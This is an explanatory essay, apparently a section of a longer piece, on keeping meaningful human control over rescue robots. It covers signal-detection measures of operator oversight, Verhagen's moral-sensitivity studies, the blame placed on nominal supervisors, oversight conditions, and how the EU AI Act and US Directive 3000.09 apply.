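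Before the robot enters service, its designers ask people how sensitive they consider various situations. They turn the answers into a rule based on features such as the number of victims and the risk of collapse, and the robot applies this rule to each decision during the mission. It explains what is at stake in the decisions it passes to the operator and gives its reasons for those it makes itself.

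The operator is only on the loop for the decisions the robot keeps. If a sensitive decision is misclassified and left to the robot, the operator will make it only if they notice the mistake and take over.

Suppose the robots in the office building face 200 decisions in an hour, of which 20 are morally sensitive. The rule flags 16 of these and nine harmless ones, so the operator receives 25 decisions. The robots handle the other 175, including four sensitive ones. The table shows what might happen to those 175.

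| Decisions the robots keep | Operator takes over | Operator doesn't intervene |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive (4) | 1 hit | 3 misses |
| Not sensitive (171) | 6 false alarms | 165 correct rejections |

The terms come from signal detection theory, which Verhagen and colleagues use to measure how well the operator supervises the robot. The hit rate is the share of misclassified sensitive decisions that the operator takes over, here 1 ÷ (1 + 3) = 25%. The true discovery rate is the share of interventions that were necessary, here 1 ÷ (1 + 6) = 14%.

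The operator would have to check all 175 decisions to be sure of finding the four sensitive ones. At ten seconds each, this would take 29 minutes, on top of the time needed for the 25 decisions the robots passed to the operator. In the example, a person makes 17 of the 20 sensitive decisions, or 85%, but one of the other three may be whether to enter the unstable room.

Designers can make the rule more cautious so that it misses fewer sensitive decisions. Suppose it flags 19 of the 20 sensitive decisions, along with 54 harmless ones. The robots now make only one sensitive decision themselves, but the operator receives 73 decisions instead of 25. At 15 seconds each, these take about 18 minutes instead of about six.

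The hit rate can be misleading on its own. With the more cautious rule, an operator who overlooks the one remaining case has a hit rate of zero, even though a person made 19 of the 20 sensitive decisions. A test of the scheme should therefore also report how many sensitive decisions the robot recognised.

### What five experts thought

The 2024 study was an online focus group and did not test the scheme. Five experts on meaningful human control, with backgrounds in engineering, law, human factors and computer science, spent about an hour and a half discussing how to measure such control. The researchers presented six deliberately provocative statements and analysed the discussion.

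Two of the experts considered the hit rate and misses important but were much less concerned about false alarms, because an operator who intervenes unnecessarily is still exercising control. This is a reasonable view of control, though unnecessary interventions also take time the operator may need for a survivor. All five experts thought misses caused by overload indicate a lack of meaningful human control. One described the problem as "operator capacity being lower than their responsibility".

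The experts also warned against judging control by a single outcome, because a person with full control can make a mistake and a robot that nobody controls can do the right thing by chance. To interpret a miss, investigators need to know why it happened. If the operator had no way to recognise that a decision was sensitive, the fault may lie with the design.

Most of the experts saw value in the cascade approach, a method for scoring traceability. It rates the operator's control, their involvement, their ability to understand and interact with the robot, and their understanding of their own moral responsibility. A low score at one step limits the scores that follow, so the final score reflects the weakest point. The experts preferred to see the separate scores as well, and an example in Verhagen's later thesis shows why. An overloaded operator scores 4 for understanding both the robot and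 their responsibility, but 0 for interacting with the robot. An inexperienced operator scores 2 for all three. The overloaded operator has the lower final score, 0 against 2, but may be easier to help because only their interaction with the robot needs to improve.

### Tests of the scheme

In *Transparent and Explainable Agents for Human-Agent Teaming*, Verhagen (2026) tested the scheme with 72 people in a simulated fire. The participants came from the university and personal contacts, and most were under 35. Each worked in turn with two software agents to find and rescue victims in a building with 14 offices.

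The agents rated the moral sensitivity of each decision on a scale from 0 to 6. Verhagen chose the features with advice from firefighters and derived the formulas from a survey of 54 people. One formula rated the decision to send in a firefighter to rescue a critically injured victim:

*sensitivity = 6.47 − 0.05 × minutes until collapse − 1.91 (if the temperature is below the safety limit) − 0.48 (if the victim is close to the source of the fire)*

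One agent handed decisions rated above 3.5 to a human, and the other handed over only those rated above 5. According to the survey, people became uncomfortable with a machine making the decision when the rating reached about 4.2.

Suppose the temperature is above the safety limit, the victim is far from the source of the fire and the building will collapse in 30 minutes. The rating is 6.47 − 1.5 = 4.97. The cautious agent would ask the human, but the more autonomous one would decide by itself whether to send a firefighter in. With 60 minutes left, the rating is 3.47, so neither agent would ask. A rule that reproduces average opinions can therefore leave a life-threatening decision to the machine.

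The cautious agent handed 71% of its decisions to the operator and the more autonomous agent 19%, but only 38 of the 72 participants noticed the difference. If operators often don't know how much a robot is deciding, they probably don't understand the system well enough for tracing.

Of the 38 who noticed, 22 preferred the cautious agent, 11 preferred the more autonomous one and five had no preference. Verhagen concludes that people prefer to be more involved. The 22 are less than a third of all participants, but the conclusion is also supported by participants overriding the cautious agent's allocations less often and trusting its morality more.

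The results also confirmed the scheme's weak point. When the more autonomous agent kept decisions rated 4.2 or higher, participants took back only 27% of them on average. By the study's standard, they should have taken back all of them. That standard is based on how comfortable people felt in the survey, and Verhagen acknowledges that no threshold is objectively correct.

The agents gave each of three groups a different kind of explanation. One group received only basic information, including the sensitivity rating. Another also saw how much each feature contributed to the rating, and the third saw the possible consequences of each option. People who saw the consequences took back more decisions, and with the more autonomous agent this difference grew as the rating rose. At the unstable room, telling the operator that entering could bring down the ceiling may therefore be more useful than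 showing which sensor readings raised the rating.

However, the kind of explanation had no significant effect on the overall score for meaningful human control. This score was the lowest of five measures, which included understanding the agent and feeling in control. It averaged 51% with the cautious agent and 47% with the more autonomous one, a small but statistically significant difference. The participants were not professional firefighters, who might recognise dangerous decisions more quickly or have more confidence to intervene.

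Firefighters who advised Verhagen on a later system, TEAMS, wanted active control over the robot, so the robot proposes three destinations and explains them, and the operator chooses one. This puts the operator in the loop for every destination, so the robot doesn't have to judge which ones are morally sensitive. Four people who used the system in person liked it, but 26 people who watched videos rated it worse than joystick control for workload, situation awareness and usability. Neither group's ratings are a good guide to how well it would work for firefighters at a real fire.

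Van der Waa, Verdult and colleagues (2021), in *Moral Decision Making in Human-Agent Teams*, had health professionals work with a software agent on a simulated triage task, with too few resources to follow every medical guideline. The health professionals felt in control when the consequences of decisions appeared quickly, but felt less control and less responsibility when the consequences appeared much later. They also made little use of the agent's explanations during the task, although they afterwards described them as useful.

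An operator who tells the robots to search the canteen first could determine who survives, but may not learn the result for an hour. Rejecting an image brings an immediate response on the screen and may feel more important, even if it matters less.

### Blame without control

A fire service could meet a demand for human oversight by naming one operator as the supervisor of all its robots. But that person may then take the blame for decisions they had no real chance to change. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", because they absorb the blame and protect the rest of the system, much as the front of a car absorbs a collision.

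Kozlovski discusses the 2018 crash in which an Uber test car, in autonomous mode with a safety driver on board, killed the pedestrian Elaine Herzberg. People have debated whether the driver, the engineers, the company or the lawmakers who permitted the tests were responsible. Kozlovski argues that simply declaring the driver or an engineer responsible would not satisfy the tracing condition. The responsible person needs suitable training for the role, and the system must technically allow them to act.

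*Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control* similarly criticizes the military practice of requiring an operator somewhere in the decision chain. The operator often has little time and only part of the relevant information, and may passively accept what the machine proposes. A rescue operator could easily be in this position. If three robots issue thirty-second warnings while the operator is on the radio, the log will record that the operator had a working stop button and did not respond to any of the warnings.

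*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) sets out four conditions that a person must meet to oversee a system effectively. The table applies them to the operator when a robot is about to enter the unstable room.

| Condition | The operator meets it if | The operator fails it if |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | A stop command will reach the robot in time | The link is down or the warning is too short |
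| Epistemic access, or sufficient knowledge | They can see the ceiling and know what the robot will do | The screen shows only a moving dot |
| Self-control | They are alert and able to carry out their decision | They are exhausted, or the work is too dull for anyone to stay attentive |
| Fitting intentions | They want to prevent harm while giving the search due weight | They ignore the danger because they want to search more rooms than another team |

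According to Sterz and colleagues, someone who meets the first three conditions is morally responsible for the oversight, and someone who also has fitting intentions is effective at it. An operator who could not stop the robot, or could not have known about the danger, is therefore not morally responsible for failing to stop it, whatever their job description says. A fire service could still appoint a supervisor in name only, but investigators would have a reason not to blame that person.

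The conditions are also useful before a mission for identifying what needs fixing. More training won't help an operator whose stop command arrives too late, and a faster link won't help one who cannot see the ceiling. Some remedies have side effects. Requiring operators to justify their decisions may make them more careful, but if they have to write a report only when they override the robot, they may not intervene even when they have doubts.

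Sterz and colleagues deliberately do not specify how much knowledge or power is sufficient, because this depends on the situation. Their conditions therefore apply widely, but a manufacturer and an injured person's lawyer could use them to reach opposite conclusions about the same operator. The earlier veto calculation gives a more precise test of causal power, since an operator whose stop command would take effect too late has no effective power over the robot.

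The conditions can clear the operator without identifying anyone else who is responsible. Several people may share responsibility, including the engineer who set the warning time and the commander who assigned too many robots to one person. Kozlovski usefully distinguishes being answerable from being accountable. Someone is answerable if they are in a position to explain a decision, and accountable if they deserve blame or praise for it. After a collapse, the operator may be the best person to explain what was on the screen but may not deserve blame for what the robot did.

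Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven note that criminal responsibility usually requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity, while some compensation rules require only a simple form of causal control. A court might therefore order an organisation to compensate a victim even if no individual is guilty of a crime.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires effective human oversight of the AI systems it classifies as high-risk. The aim of Article 14 is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. As quoted by Sterz and colleagues, it requires providers to enable overseers to do the following, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

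- Understand the system's abilities and limitations, and monitor it for faults.
- Remain aware of automation bias.
- Interpret the output correctly.
- Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output.
- Intervene, or stop the system in a safe state.

Most of the list concerns power and knowledge, and it has no direct equivalent of fitting intentions, although the Act's penalties give organisations a reason to comply. Sterz and colleagues criticise the list as a loose collection that mixes specific requirements, such as a stop button, with very general ones. They also note that it mentions understanding a system's output but not its input. The operator of a thermal detector needs to understand both, because a "no person" label is unreliable if dust covers the camera.

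Article 14 of the EU AI Act doesn't generally specify whether a person must approve an action or only be able to stop it. The main exception is remote biometric identification, where two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. For other high-risk systems, an operator on the loop could satisfy the requirements if they have enough information and time. The article also refers to stopping a system in a safe state, which matters for rescue robots because a drone in a stairwell would fall if its motors were cut.

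These duties do not apply yet. The EU's Digital Omnibus on AI, which amended the Act and entered into force on 27 July 2026, postpones the obligations for high-risk systems, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The obligations will apply to the sensitive uses listed in Annex III of the Act from 2 December 2027, according to AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by the Slovenian regulator. The rules for AI in regulated products follow on 2 August 2028.

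### Whether rescue robots fall under the Act

The AI Act has no separate category for rescue robots, so how it applies to them depends on the type of machine and what the software does. The table shows how the Act most likely applies to the equipment at the office building.

| Equipment | Main legal route | Would Article 14 apply directly? |
|---|---|---|
| Tracked ground robots | Machinery Regulation | No, but similar requirements are due by 2 August 2028 |
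| Drone | EU aviation rules | No, but new aviation rules must take the AI Act's requirements into account |
| Software that sets priorities for sending out rescue crews | Annex III of the AI Act | Probably, from 2 December 2027 |

The Machinery Regulation sets safety requirements for machines sold in the EU. The Omnibus moved it from Section A of the AI Act's Annex I, where products were subject to both sets of rules, to Section B. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* quotes the EU as saying the move was meant to simplify the rules for machinery that contains AI. The amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) lists the few articles that still apply to high-risk systems in Section B products, and Article 14 is not among them.

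The oversight requirements should return through the Machinery Regulation. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, the European Commission must add the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems to Annex III of the Machinery Regulation, and these should apply by 2 August 2028. They include everything in Chapter III, Section 2 of the AI Act, which contains *Article 14*. A manufacturer planning a robot for 2029 should therefore expect a similar oversight duty, but can't yet know its exact wording.

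Even then, the requirements won't cover all the software on a robot. AI in a machine is high-risk only if it is a safety component and the machine needs an independent conformity assessment. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the official text of the Omnibus, a safety component must be intended to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Software intended only for user assistance, efficiency, automation or convenience doesn't count.

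Software that stops a robot before it hits a person would probably be a safety component, but software that chooses the shortest route through an empty corridor would not. The survivor detector is harder to classify because its manufacturer could describe it as assistance for the operator, even though a missed detection could be fatal. The provider determines the intended purpose, so this description could affect whether the oversight requirements apply.

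Annex III of the AI Act applies more directly to some software. It covers systems for dispatching emergency services, including firefighters, or for setting dispatch priorities. A program that decides which building a crew should go to first would fit this description well, but it is less clear whether a program that ranks rooms after the crew has arrived would also fit.

The Machinery Regulation, which applies from January 2027, also requires autonomous mobile machines to have a supervisory function that lets a person receive information remotely and stop the machine, restart it or move it to a safe position. The machine must not be able to operate when this function is inactive. Strictly interpreted, the rule could prevent a robot from searching beyond radio range. It suits a warehouse better than a collapsed building, where stopping is not always the safest default.

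### A US rule that separates kinds of supervision

The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09 does not apply to civilian rescue robots, but it is a useful comparison because it classifies weapons by the kind of human supervision. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* describes three categories. With semi-autonomous weapons, an operator selects every target. Operator-supervised autonomous weapons can select and engage targets themselves, but a person can monitor and stop them. Other autonomous weapons can select and engage targets without further human intervention.

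The directive requires all of these weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This judgment can include decisions about when, where and why to use a weapon, and doesn't require a person to control each weapon manually. In this respect, the directive is closer to Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account than to a demand that someone approve every action.

The categories affect which weapons need additional review. Autonomous weapons generally need one by senior officials before development and another before use. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt, as are some supervised weapons that defend bases or vehicles against fast attacks, where waiting for approval could be fatal. The AI Act instead gives one general list of oversight abilities and leaves providers to work out how they apply.

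The original 2012 directive also barred uncrewed platforms with semi-autonomous weapons, if they lost contact, from selecting and engaging targets that an authorised operator had not already chosen. A similar rule for rescue robots could let a robot that lost contact continue through rooms the operator had already approved, but forbid it to enter an unstable room without a new decision.
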